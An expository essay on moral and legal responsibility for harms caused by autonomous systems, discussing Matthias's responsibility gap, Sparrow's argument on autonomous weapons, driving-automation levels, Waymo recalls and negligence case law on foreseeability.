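# Control, predictability and responsibility for autonomous systems

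## When a person is responsible for what a machine does

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions without a person commanding each one. The usual example is the self-driving car, but missiles that find their own targets, care robots that adjust their grip to the person they lift, and programs that trade shares are others. When such a machine hurts somebody, people want to know who deserves blame, who owes an explanation, who pays, and who has to stop it happening again. Philosophers approach these questions with two old requirements for responsibility, both of which are harder to meet when a machine chooses its own actions. The control condition requires that the person had suitable control over the act or its outcome. The knowledge condition, also called the epistemic condition, requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and risking.

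### The candle

The division of responsibility for everyday objects is so familiar that few people notice it. If a man leaves a candle burning under a curtain and goes to bed, and the house burns down, he is to blame. If the house burns down because the candle exploded on the dinner table, the blame goes to the manufacturer.

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), ties responsibility for a device to control over it. A device's operating manual lists what the device will do in normal use and under what conditions. The user can then predict what the device will do and decide how to handle it, so the manual in effect transfers control from maker to user, and the user accepts responsibility by switching the device on. Candles have no manual, but nearly everyone in a given society knows how they behave. Exploding is not part of that expected behavior, so if a candle explodes, the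 user loses control and responsibility returns to the maker.

Matthias's version is stricter than the story of the curtain. On his view, an owner who burns the house down while using the candle properly is still fully responsible. At least one court has ruled differently, in a case described in lg2g.info's *Tiny Candle*. After a fire nearly destroyed a living room, the insurer sued a friend of the household for the money, but nobody could establish who had knocked the candle over. The court held that lighting a candle does not by itself raise the risk enough to justify liability, though leaving it unattended would have, and the insurer bore the loss. So a person can control an object, in the sense of the manual, and still owe nothing because they did nothing careless with it.

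Sometimes a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible, which Matthias calls a responsibility gap. He imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. The technician had too little control to deserve blame and no one else was at fault, so society covers the cost through taxes or insurance. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

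### What counts as control

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the usual two conditions, control and knowledge, and treats them as jointly sufficient. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, instead lists a causal link to the harm, the ability to deliberate and decide, and knowledge. Matthias thinks a person must also keep control of events after setting them in motion, but the chapter denies this. Much of the later argument about machines concerns this disagreement over what a person must control and for how long.

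Matthias takes his notion of control from the free will philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998). In their account, a person has "guidance control" over an act when the mechanism that produces it is the person's own and responds to reasons. A mechanism is whatever process actually produces an act, such as deliberation, habit or, when the person lacks control, a seizure.

A mechanism becomes a person's own gradually. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, traces this to moral education, through which children come to believe that their choices affect the world around them and that other people may fairly resent or thank them for what they do. A person who has acquired these beliefs has, in Fischer's phrase, taken responsibility for the way they act.

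Responding to reasons involves both recognising them and reacting to them. Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising than for reacting, and call the combination moderate reasons-responsiveness. A person must recognise reasons in a pattern that others can understand, but need only be capable of acting on them. Someone who sees that he ought to slow down near a school, and speeds past anyway, meets this standard. If responsibility required always acting on a sufficient reason, nobody who gave in to temptation could be to blame. But it would be too lax to accept anyone who might respond to some reason, however odd. That would include a driver who would slow down to avoid a fine of 100 euros but not one of 200, even though he has no intelligible grasp of reasons.

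Fischer calls the power to have done otherwise regulative control. Guidance control does not include this power, and he told Richard Marshall in an interview that a person can be responsible without it. The argument relies on a type of case that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. A surgeon has secretly put a device in a man's brain that will make him press a button if he is about to choose not to. The man presses it for his own reasons, and the device never activates. He could not have done otherwise, yet most people would still blame him. William Rowe objected that the man still has one alternative, since he could have failed to bring about the decision himself. Fischer replied that such a slight alternative could not make someone responsible who otherwise would not be.

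Matthias does not quite follow this account, because he requires that a responsible person be able to select from a set of available alternatives. That sounds much more like regulative control, and a reader who sides with Fischer could reject that part of his test. Machines also complicate responsibility for outcomes. Fischer and Ravizza extend their account from acts to outcomes by adding that what happens in the world must depend in a regular way on what the person does. That link is short when the person uses a hammer, but with an autonomous system it runs through the machine's own selection of actions.

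### What a person has to know

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. To deserve blame, John plausibly has to be aware of four things: what he is doing (starting a treadmill with someone on it, not just switching on a light), what makes it wrong, what its consequences may be, and that he could do something else. Philosophers dispute each of these requirements. For example, some hold that John must believe the act is wrong, while others hold that it is enough for him to believe it will hurt Mary.

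"Knowledge" is a loose term for what responsibility requires. In a case from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, a man poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist who is notorious for selling sugar in its place. The man had no good grounds for believing it was arsenic, so strictly he did not know it was, but he is no less blameworthy. The belief may not have to be in mind at the time, either. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems to be at fault.

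Ignorance excuses a person only if they are not to blame for it. If John mistook the button for a light switch because he had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet, or had walked past a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill", most philosophers would say his excuse fails or is at least weaker. This "should have known" half of the condition matters a great deal for machines, because almost no one who uses one understands how it works.

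The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients during the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), from the same encyclopedia, reports that one operator testified she had grown used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She ignored them and so missed an overdose, which raises the question of whether she should have known. The software also had errors, the testing was poor, and the company had exaggerated the machine's reliability. The investigators found it hard to blame any single person.

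What someone should have known also depends on what people in their field knew at the time. The same entry describes a programmer who released a self-copying program, or "worm", on the early internet and was surprised by how fast it spread. He was arguably not negligent, because few people had seen a worm before, but a programmer today would get little sympathy for the same excuse.

### One crash, several people

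"Responsible" has several meanings, and a different person can be responsible in each. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* starts with the weakest, which is causing an outcome. A scientist with a fly in her eye stumbles and drops a tube of poison, and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but nobody would punish her for them. If she had dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be morally responsible. She also had a duty to check the tube for cracks beforehand, whatever happened to it later.

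Zoë Porter's *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021) describes a crash that can be used to test the distinctions. Jacinta's self-driving car takes a detour down a street where trees cast striped shadows across the road. A small child runs out from behind parked cars. The flickering light delays the sensors by a few seconds, so when the car signals Jacinta to take over, she doesn't have enough time. The car hits and injures the child.

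Porter's version has no obvious culprit. In a fuller version, a test manager at the manufacturer had seen the sensors fail under trees and approved the car anyway. He is blameworthy, which means that he deserves blame for a fault in what he did. He has since left the company. The present head of safety joined after the car went on sale and has done nothing wrong, but she is answerable, meaning that the child's mother can rightly demand that she explain and justify how the car came to be on the road. The company may also have liability, a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Where the law imposes strict liability, the company would have this duty even if nobody had been at fault. The engineers who now maintain the software had no part in the crash, but they have a forward-looking duty to find the defect and correct it in every other car.

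Jacinta started the car, so she is part of the cause of what happened, but on these facts she bears little responsibility beyond that. She would share the blame if she had dismissed a warning that morning about driving in broken sunlight.

Writers on machines do not always distinguish these kinds of responsibility. Matthias combines answerability and blameworthiness by defining responsibility as either being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked or being a proper target of resentment and praise. For most purposes, he also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. Porter, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, separates whether a harm is attributable to someone, so that it makes sense to judge them for it, from whether the judgement should be blame. Finding a gap in one kind of responsibility does not establish a gap in the others.

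### What "autonomous" means for a machine

In moral philosophy, an autonomous person governs their own life by forming goals, reflecting on them and acting on them. Engineers mean much less by the word. Porter calls their sense negative autonomy, a degree of independence from human control, and describes three dimensions of it. A machine can be independent of human intervention, carrying out some or all of a task without anyone stepping in. It can be independent of human oversight, so that nobody watches it continuously. It can also be independent of explicit instruction, when engineers let it learn how to reach a result instead of writing out the steps.

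How much of a task a system handles and how closely people supervise it can vary independently. A lane-keeping system handles only part of a journey but might operate with hardly anyone watching, while a car that drives the whole way might have an operator in a control centre following every turn. Jacinta's car had a good deal of autonomy in the engineers' sense, since it detected a traffic jam and selected another route. It was up to Jacinta to decide whether the shopping was worth the trip and whether the trip was worth the risk to other people.

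### The levels of driving automation

The common scale for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It runs from 0 to 5 and mainly corresponds to Porter's dimension of intervention. A level describes a driving feature while it is switched on, so the same car can operate at Level 2 in town and Level 3 on a motorway.

| Level | Who drives | Who must watch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person; the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency | The person, all the time |
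| 1 | The person, while the system handles either steering or speed | The person, all the time |
| 2 | The person still counts as the driver, while the system handles both steering and speed | The person, all the time |
| 3 | The system, under set conditions | Nobody has to watch the road, but the person must be ready to take over on request |
| 4 | The system, under set conditions | Nobody; the system can bring the car to a safe state by itself |
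| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | Nobody |

The largest change for the person inside comes between Levels 3 and 4. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on modelling autonomous vehicles in formal logic, notes that cars at Levels 4 and 5 may have no steering wheel or brake pedal, and concludes that a user who cannot intervene cannot be responsible for the driving. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), responsibility passes to the human when a self-driving car breaks down in a dangerous situation. That is possible at Level 3, where someone is supposed to be ready to take over, but a person in a car without pedals could not take control.

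Even specialists don't always distinguish clearly between Level 3 and Level 4. Porter groups them together as levels at which people still have oversight duties, and describes Jacinta's car as fully autonomous. But the car depended on her to take over within seconds, which makes it Level 3 under SAE's definitions.

### Direct control, supervision and design

A person can control a machine in at least three ways. Direct control is moment-by-moment command, as with a hammer or a brake pedal. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines supervisory control as control in which a human sets high-level goals, monitors the system and intervenes only if necessary. In control by design, the people who build and approve a system decide in advance what it can sense, how fast it may go, where it may operate and when it must stop.

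The three kinds of control can overlap, and between them is shared control, where a person and a computer make decisions together. They also give people very different views of the situation. A driver with a foot on the brake sees the child. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that designers of automated decision systems settle in advance how a system will decide and rarely see the people it affects, sometimes years later. In Jacinta's street, nobody had direct control when the child ran out. Jacinta had supervisory control for a few seconds, which was not long enough to use it. The engineers had made their choices long before, without knowing about that street or that child, though they may have known something about trees and sunlight.

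## How learning machines weaken their makers' control

Control by design depends on engineers being able to settle in advance how a machine will behave. Matthias argued in 2004 that they are losing this ability, because a machine that learns does not stay as they made it. He ends his paper with a numbered list of five points. Rearranged, and with his starting assumption about justice added, the argument runs roughly like this:

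1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. Some machines learn while they are in use, so their behaviour comes to depend on surroundings that nobody can fully predict or control.
3. The maker of such a machine therefore cannot predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
4. The operator cannot do so either, since no manual can list the machine's behaviour and human supervision is often impossible or too expensive.
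5. So for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to bear responsibility justly.
6. People will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that morality and law must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap, though he does not propose one. Premise 1 is about justice, and the Cambridge handbook chapter would dispute it if "control" means control that continues once the machine is running. Premises 2 to 4 are mostly about engineering, so they may be true of only some machines.

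### What the programmer loses

Matthias begins with ordinary programming. Someone who programs in a language such as C writes every statement, can inspect the program at any time, and can explain it to an observer, who can check the explanation. Matthias overstates this control when he says that mistakes in such a program are always the programmer's and that she can always find and fix them. The Therac-25 radiation machine ran ordinary software, and investigators still struggled to blame any one person for its overdoses. But he uses ordinary programming as a baseline, and each newer method takes away some of the control that programmers have there.

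With logic programs, the programmer loses control of the execution flow, the order in which the computer carries out its steps. She writes facts and rules, and separate software searches them for an answer in a way she may not know. Matthias does not think this is a big loss. For example, an expert system that diagnoses motor faults stores its knowledge as explicit rules, so someone can find and correct the rule behind a bad diagnosis.

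With a neural network, the trainer can no longer read what the system contains. A network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. During training, the computer compares the network's output with the desired output for each example and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the difference. What the network has learned is spread across all the weights and isn't listed anywhere. The trainer can feed in test patterns and observe the output, but she cannot look up what the network contains or, which Matthias thinks is even more important, what is missing from it. She may not know the rule herself, since people can train a network to read smudged print without being able to write down how to do it.

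Reinforcement learning removes the line between training and use. The system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, and in Matthias's account it does this in its working environment. He describes a group of 16 lifts in a 90-floor tower. During a week-long conference on floor 34, the system should learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, and afterwards it should learn to stop. Because it learns by trial and error, it will inevitably make some mistakes, even if there is a mathematical proof that its performance will eventually approach an optimum. The maker has to permit these mistakes, and she can never fully check what the system has stored, because the stored information keeps changing.

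In genetic programming, a kind of simulated evolution, the maker no longer writes the code herself. A genetic algorithm also simulates evolution. To get through a maze, it can generate many random sequences of left and right turns, discard the ones that keep hitting walls, and recombine the others until one reaches the exit. Its designer still decides what the symbols in each sequence mean. In genetic programming, however, the computer evolves a whole program, which according to Matthias the maker cannot check for errors.

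Mobile agents such as search-engine crawlers, missiles and robot pets also act out of their maker's sight, so if something goes wrong, she may not hear about it until it is too late to step in.

These losses of control are fairly independent of each other, although Matthias presents them as a steady progression from coder to "creator of software organisms". A neural network can be unreadable and still respond to the same input in the same way every day, and evolved code can stay fixed once evolution ends. Of these methods, only learning in use changes a machine's behaviour after it leaves its maker.

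### The rover and the lift

Matthias then supposes that the Mars vehicle has a program that learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, the vehicle stores a picture of it with an estimate of how easy it was to cross. When the camera next records similar ground, the program uses the estimate to decide whether to drive around it. The vehicle falls into a hole again, but the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was suitable, that she implemented it correctly, and that the decision relied on data the vehicle collected only after it landed.

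Her defence is weaker than it looks because she chose the method's underlying assumption, that similar-looking ground is similar to drive on, and could have tested it on Earth. If a crust of sand over a hole looked like firm ground that the vehicle had already crossed, that assumption failed, regardless of which pictures the vehicle had stored. The learning excuses her only if it went wrong in a way that no sensible test would have revealed.

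A better example is an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer replies that the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented the wait. It may even be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimise waiting time across all users, though one of them could still have a terrible wait. Matthias accepts this defence. In a footnote he rejects statistical prediction as a solution, because a good average doesn't guarantee how any particular ride will go. He allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

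However, a manufacturer that cannot predict a wait may still be able to prevent it. It could add a fixed rule that no call goes unanswered for more than five minutes and let the learning system optimise within that limit. Premise 3 combines the ability to predict exactly what a machine will do with the ability to rule out some of the things it might do, and learning threatens the first ability much more than the second.

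Fixed limits work better for some behaviours than for others. Matthias also imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which discovers that galloping saves battery power. It then injures a small child while running around the apartment. The maker could cap the dog's speed. But a rule against running into children would require the dog to recognise children, and engineers would probably have to train a network to do that.

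Another of Matthias's examples does not seem to depend on the program learning while in use. A program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in areas that have no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more likely, and a healthy patient receives a frightening diagnosis. Matthias thinks the programmer did the best she could and that society accepted a known risk. If this is a responsibility gap, it comes from limits of the technology that the programmer knew about in advance.

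### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war and reaches a more drastic conclusion. He imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The system makes no targeting error, and its orders are clear. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but they do not justify it. A human pilot who did the same would be committing a war crime.

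Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if somebody can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. To kill people when nobody can bear it, he says, is to treat them like vermin, and their relatives have a right to know who decided that they should die and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons for which this is normal, and he thinks it is also part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

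Sparrow then considers who could be responsible for the bombing. The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it anyway takes on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow argues that blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

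The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for responsibility, at least for some weapons. An officer who orders long-range artillery to fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible if they do. Sparrow thinks the same holds for the weapons of 2007, and for any weapon that is autonomous only in being somewhat unpredictable. But armies want autonomous weapons because they expect them to choose targets well, often more reliably than older weapons hit theirs. If the machine really does choose, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible.

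That leaves the machine. Sparrow rules it out because something can be responsible only if it can be punished, and punishment requires the ability to suffer. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who has enough autonomy that his commander does not control what he does, but not enough understanding to be responsible himself. An army could decide that the officer will answer for whatever the weapon does, but it would then risk punishing officers for acts they could not control. If it does not hold the officer responsible, it wrongs the people the weapon kills. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias had thought people would keep using learning machines whatever philosophers said.

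The most doubtful step in Sparrow's argument is his claim that the commander is not responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. An artillery officer does not control where each shell lands either, and Sparrow still holds him responsible. The difference between the two cases has to come from the machine's power to choose, but Sparrow says that the sense in which an autonomous weapon "could" attack another target must remain somewhat mysterious. His comparison with child soldiers can also count against him. Many people would put most of the blame for a child soldier's killings on the adult who sent the child to fight, and critics say the same of whoever chooses to deploy an autonomous weapon.

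### Training before release

Both arguments depend on machines continuing to learn after their makers release them. Matthias thought useful machines would have to do this, but the developers of self-driving cars mostly describe systems that don't learn this way.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, uses reinforcement learning in simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the driving software practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. In the outer loop, a program called the Critic flags poor driving in the records of the real fleet. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the software on them and tests the result in the simulator. It releases the new version only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. The largest models are too big to run in a car,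 so the company trains smaller ones to imitate them and installs those. All the learning Waymo describes takes place before release, though it does not state outright that a car never adapts on the road.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the company's automated driver as "constantly learning", which seems to refer to its successive versions. The company applies twelve criteria before it releases a safety-relevant update, enters a new area or introduces a new kind of vehicle. Staff first predict that a version will be safe enough and later compare the prediction with data from the road.

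Other developers also put a checkpoint between training and use. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) sets out the process that BMW followed before releasing its first Level 3 system. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a life cycle in which engineers train and verify a model on separate data and deploy it only once it has passed every test. The first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, also assume that there is a definite system to approve. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require the manufacturer to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

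For cars like these, premise 2 is false as stated. The trial and error that Matthias worried about happens in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody. The environment still shapes the machine, since Waymo trains on what its cars encounter, but the company decides what to train on and tests the result. A company that releases fixed versions can keep a copy of each and test it again after an accident, whereas Matthias's lifts would gradually diverge from one another, and their manufacturer would not know what each had become.

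Software that is fixed at release also leaves its maker some control afterwards. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions that same day and had an interim update in every affected car, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Regulators estimated that all 3,791 cars had the defect. One mistake in such software can be present in a whole fleet, but it is also easier to say whose mistake it is.

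Sparrow's argument also changes if a weapon's makers train it, test it and then freeze it, because a fixed program, unlike a child who has grown up and left home, does not keep developing. The makers cannot say that experience in the field changed the weapon, though they can still say that they did not foresee what it would do in a new situation.

Researchers are still preparing for machines that learn in use. Matthias cited lifts that were already adapting to their buildings in 2004, and *Governable Individuals* (2026) is about governing robots and other embodied agents that keep learning.

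### What fixed software leaves unsolved

A frozen network is still unreadable. Tesla's driver-assistance system, which it calls FSD (Supervised), learned to drive by imitating people. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier seeking exemptions from European rules, says the system plans its path by "continuous probabilistic optimization" and so does not fit regulations that assume fixed rules. Much of the dossier's evidence comes from tests of behaviour, which Matthias said a network's makers would have to rely on. These include over 230,000 scenario tests on set routes in six European cities, with a pass rate above 99 percent and no safety-critical events.

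Engineers can recover some of the control they lost. Waymo's software represents objects and road features in a structured form alongside the learned signals, and a separate layer in the car checks the paths that the network generates, much like a fixed limit on the lift. But explaining a failure can still be hard. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 taxis after 13 incidents in which cars drove into freeway construction zones. The recall notice in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. These are quite different faults, and although the wording may cover different incidents, an injured worker could not tell from it which fault caused a given one.

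A maker also cannot assume that an update has worked. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, US regulators are investigating whether a Waymo update from late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place. The fault may not lie in the learned part of the software, but if it does, engineers cannot look for a faulty line of code as they could in a conventional program.

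Even if a system's software never changes, it can run into trouble in an open environment because the environment changes. In one case, a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something temporarily blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that another car came up behind police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock and tried to overtake them on the shoulder. Waymo finished an update for hand signals before it filed the recall for that problem in November. It had no finished update for closed freeway lanes, which its cars had entered eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, without any collisions or injuries. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways across the country.

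Withdrawing the cars is also control by design, since a maker who cannot predict how a machine will behave in some setting can keep it out. BMW did this from the start by limiting its Level 3 system to motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. A taxi service that covers whole cities has to handle far more varied conditions, and its engineers must decide when they have tested enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that the hardest problem was judging whether the evidence justified a release. Participants reported no generally effective way to decide what counts as safe enough.

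Fixed software can also act too quickly for people to supervise. Matthias thought supervision was impossible when a machine has more information than its operator or handles too many variables too quickly, as in a nuclear power plant. Sparrow expected that air combat would often leave a person too little time to make a decision. The same can happen on city streets. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). No remote supervisor could have done anything useful in that time. The people with some control over the force of the impact were the engineers who had decided long before how fast the car should drive on such a street and how it should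 brake.

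## What has to be foreseen: the particular act or the kind of harm

The engineers who decided how fast a Waymo taxi should drive in Santa Monica knew that children run out from behind parked cars, but they could not have known that one particular child would run out from behind one particular SUV. The knowledge condition does not specify how precisely a person must foresee the harm they risk, and much of the case for a responsibility gap depends on how precise that foresight must be.

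### An act, a rate and a limit

People who call a machine predictable can mean three things. They may mean that they can forecast a single action, such as whether this car will brake for that cyclist. They may mean that they can forecast a rate, such as how often such cars will fail to brake in a million miles. Or they may mean that they know the limits within which the machine will stay, such as that it cannot go faster than 40 mph.

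Nobody can predict the next throw of a fair die, but everyone knows that a six comes up about once in six throws and a seven never does. By contrast, a tester who has run an ordinary computer program once on some input usually knows exactly what it will do with that input next time, but may have no idea how often it will fail on customers' inputs.

Matthias's claim that makers can no longer predict machines such as the adaptive lift is well supported only for single actions. Limiting what a machine can do removes a kind of harm altogether, rather than just making it rare. For example, a car that physically cannot exceed 20 mph will never hit anyone at 60 mph.

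### Ten crashes in 100 million miles

Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has one serious crash per 10 million miles. A passenger on a 10-mile trip then has about a one-in-a-million chance of a serious crash. Someone who took that trip every day for 50 years would still have less than a 2% chance. But if the fleet drives 100 million miles a year, the company that runs it should expect 10 serious crashes a year.

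The actual number will vary from year to year. If the crashes are independent of each other and the rate stays constant, the number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. When the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k crashes is λ^k e^−λ / k!. For k = 0 this is e^−λ, so with λ = 10 the chance of a year without any serious crash is e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000, and the chance of at least one is about 99.995%. In roughly 97 years out of 100, the company would have between 4 and 17 serious crashes.

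The company therefore foresees the harm without foreseeing any particular crash. It can be almost certain that there will be a victim, even though it does not know who that will be, or which street and car will be involved.

Crashes in a real fleet are not fully independent, because the cars share software. The defect that sent one Waymo taxi into a flooded road was present in the whole fleet, so many cars could have driven into floodwater during a single storm. A shared defect like this may leave the long-run average number of crashes unchanged but make the yearly totals much more uneven, with several years of few crashes followed by one with many.

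### Matthias's footnote

Matthias dismisses statistical prediction in a footnote, using the example that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance. He thinks this does not help settle who is responsible, because it does not rule out errors.

Responsibility rarely requires certainty about what will happen. No one would excuse a man who throws bricks off a roof into a crowded street just because he could not predict whom he would hit, or whether the first brick would hit anybody.

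Matthias himself relies on statistics when he excuses the programmer of the lung-cancer program for accepting more false alarms. He is judging her by the rate of errors, since she could not have known which patients would get a false alarm. If that rate can help to excuse her, a higher rate of missed cancers should count against a programmer who accepted it to save money on follow-up tests.

He has a point, but a narrower one than he claims. A careful company and a careless one may both forecast ten crashes, so the forecast alone establishes foresight but not fault.

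### Burning oil and a paraffin lamp

Long before machines could learn, judges had to decide how much a person must foresee to be held responsible for harm. In law, negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless person owed a duty. In 1921, the English Court of Appeal decided *Polemis*, in which stevedores carelessly let a board fall into a ship's hold. The board caused a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could reasonably have expected a spark, but the court held the ship's charterers responsible for the whole loss because it was a direct result of the carelessness.

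Forty years later, the judges of the Privy Council in London rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), an appeal from New South Wales that lawyers call *The Wagon Mound*. A shipping company's employees had spilled furnace oil into a bay. The oil congealed on a dock's slipways, causing slight damage, and also caught fire, causing much more. The trial judge found that the company could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. Even the dock's owners had argued at the trial that the spill must have been petrol, since it had caught fire. The Privy Council said the essential question was whether the damage was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". It held that the company was not liable in negligence for the fire, even though the damage to the slipways was foreseeable.

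In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords considered how closely an accident must match what a reasonable person would have expected. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for their tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle took one of the lamps and went exploring. The lamp fell into the hole, and some of the paraffin vaporised and exploded, sending flames 30 feet into the air. The eight-year-old fell in and suffered severe burns. The experts agreed that no one would have expected an explosion, so the Scottish courts rejected his claim.

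The Lords disagreed, because a boy who plays with a paraffin lamp may well burn himself, and an explosion is only one way that can happen. Lord Reid wrote that the lamp was a known source of danger that had "behaved in an unpredictable way", and that this was no defence. His description fits many accidents with autonomous systems well. He made an exception for new and unexpected causes, such as a ceiling that collapses and upsets a tea urn.

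The Scottish judges and the Lords mostly agreed on the facts. They disagreed about whether to describe the accident as an explosion or as a burning, and neither judgment gives a rule for choosing. A lawyer can make any harm unforeseeable by describing it narrowly enough, or make nearly any injury foreseeable by treating "somebody gets hurt" as a kind of harm. *The Wagon Mound* rules out at least the very broad descriptions, since "damage to the dock from oil" would have covered the fire, which the court held was unforeseeable.

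The striped shadows in Porter's example of the self-driving car are like the paraffin vapour, because the harm was foreseeable even though the way it came about was not. A manufacturer that had been careless in testing its sensors could not escape liability by saying that nobody had thought of the shadows of trees. The same is true of most of Matthias's examples. Any maker of a robot dog that runs around an apartment can foresee that it may run into a child, whether or not anyone foresaw that it would gallop. But if the dog learned to switch on the oven to keep its battery warm, and the kitchen burned down, the maker would have a much stronger argument that it was in the same position as the shipping company.

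So a system that learns can cause harm that nobody should have foreseen, but only if the harm is of a new kind, not just an old kind caused in a new way. Even then, the maker must show that a reasonable developer would not have thought of it. Makers have a related defence in product liability, that nobody could have discovered the defect.

### A foreseeable harm that was nobody's fault

Foreseeing a kind of harm is not enough to make a person negligent. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a woman sued a cricket club after a ball hit her as she stood outside her home. The top of the club's fence was 17 feet above the pitch and about 78 yards from the batsman. A neighbour said that balls had reached his property five or six times in 30 years, so the club could have foreseen that another would come over one day. The House of Lords still ruled for the club because the chance that a ball would hurt someone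 was so small.

A fleet operator might try the same defence. The imaginary fleet's risk of a serious crash is one in a million on any one trip, which sounds safer than living next to the cricket ground, but over a year serious crashes are almost certain. The relevant figure should depend on what the person was choosing. The risk per trip is the right one for a passenger, who chooses a single trip, but the operator chooses to run the whole fleet. A precaution that looks pointless for one trip may prevent several crashes a year across the fleet.

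The operator is not careless just because it is almost certain that a crash will happen. Human drivers covering the same 100 million miles might have had 20 serious crashes instead of 10, and the operator may have taken every sensible precaution.

### Blame and compensation

For blame, the lawyers' view of foresight seems better. Someone who knows that their choice will probably injure people satisfies the knowledge condition, even if they cannot say whom or when. Matthias's footnote would excuse too many people, including the man with the bricks. But the blame has to be for something the person did badly, such as skipping a test or ignoring reports of near misses, and not simply for the crash.

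The severity of the harm also affects blame and compensation differently. Lord Reid said that a careless person must pay even if the damage is "a good deal greater in extent" than anyone could have foreseen. That makes sense for compensation, because the boy needed enough money for his burns. It makes less sense to say that the workmen became worse people when the vapour exploded. They left a manhole unguarded for a quarter of an hour, and they would have been just as careless if no child had come by.

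In *The Wagon Mound*, the Privy Council called it "fundamentally false" to use foreseeability to decide whether someone is culpable but not what they must pay for. Suppose a careless act does the same unforeseeable damage to two people, and also some foreseeable damage to one of them. Under the old rule, only that person could recover for the unforeseeable damage, which the judges thought indefensible. Their argument is good within negligence law, where people pay because they were at fault. For the same reason, negligence law gives nothing to the victims of a careful operator, even if the operator confidently predicted that there would be victims.

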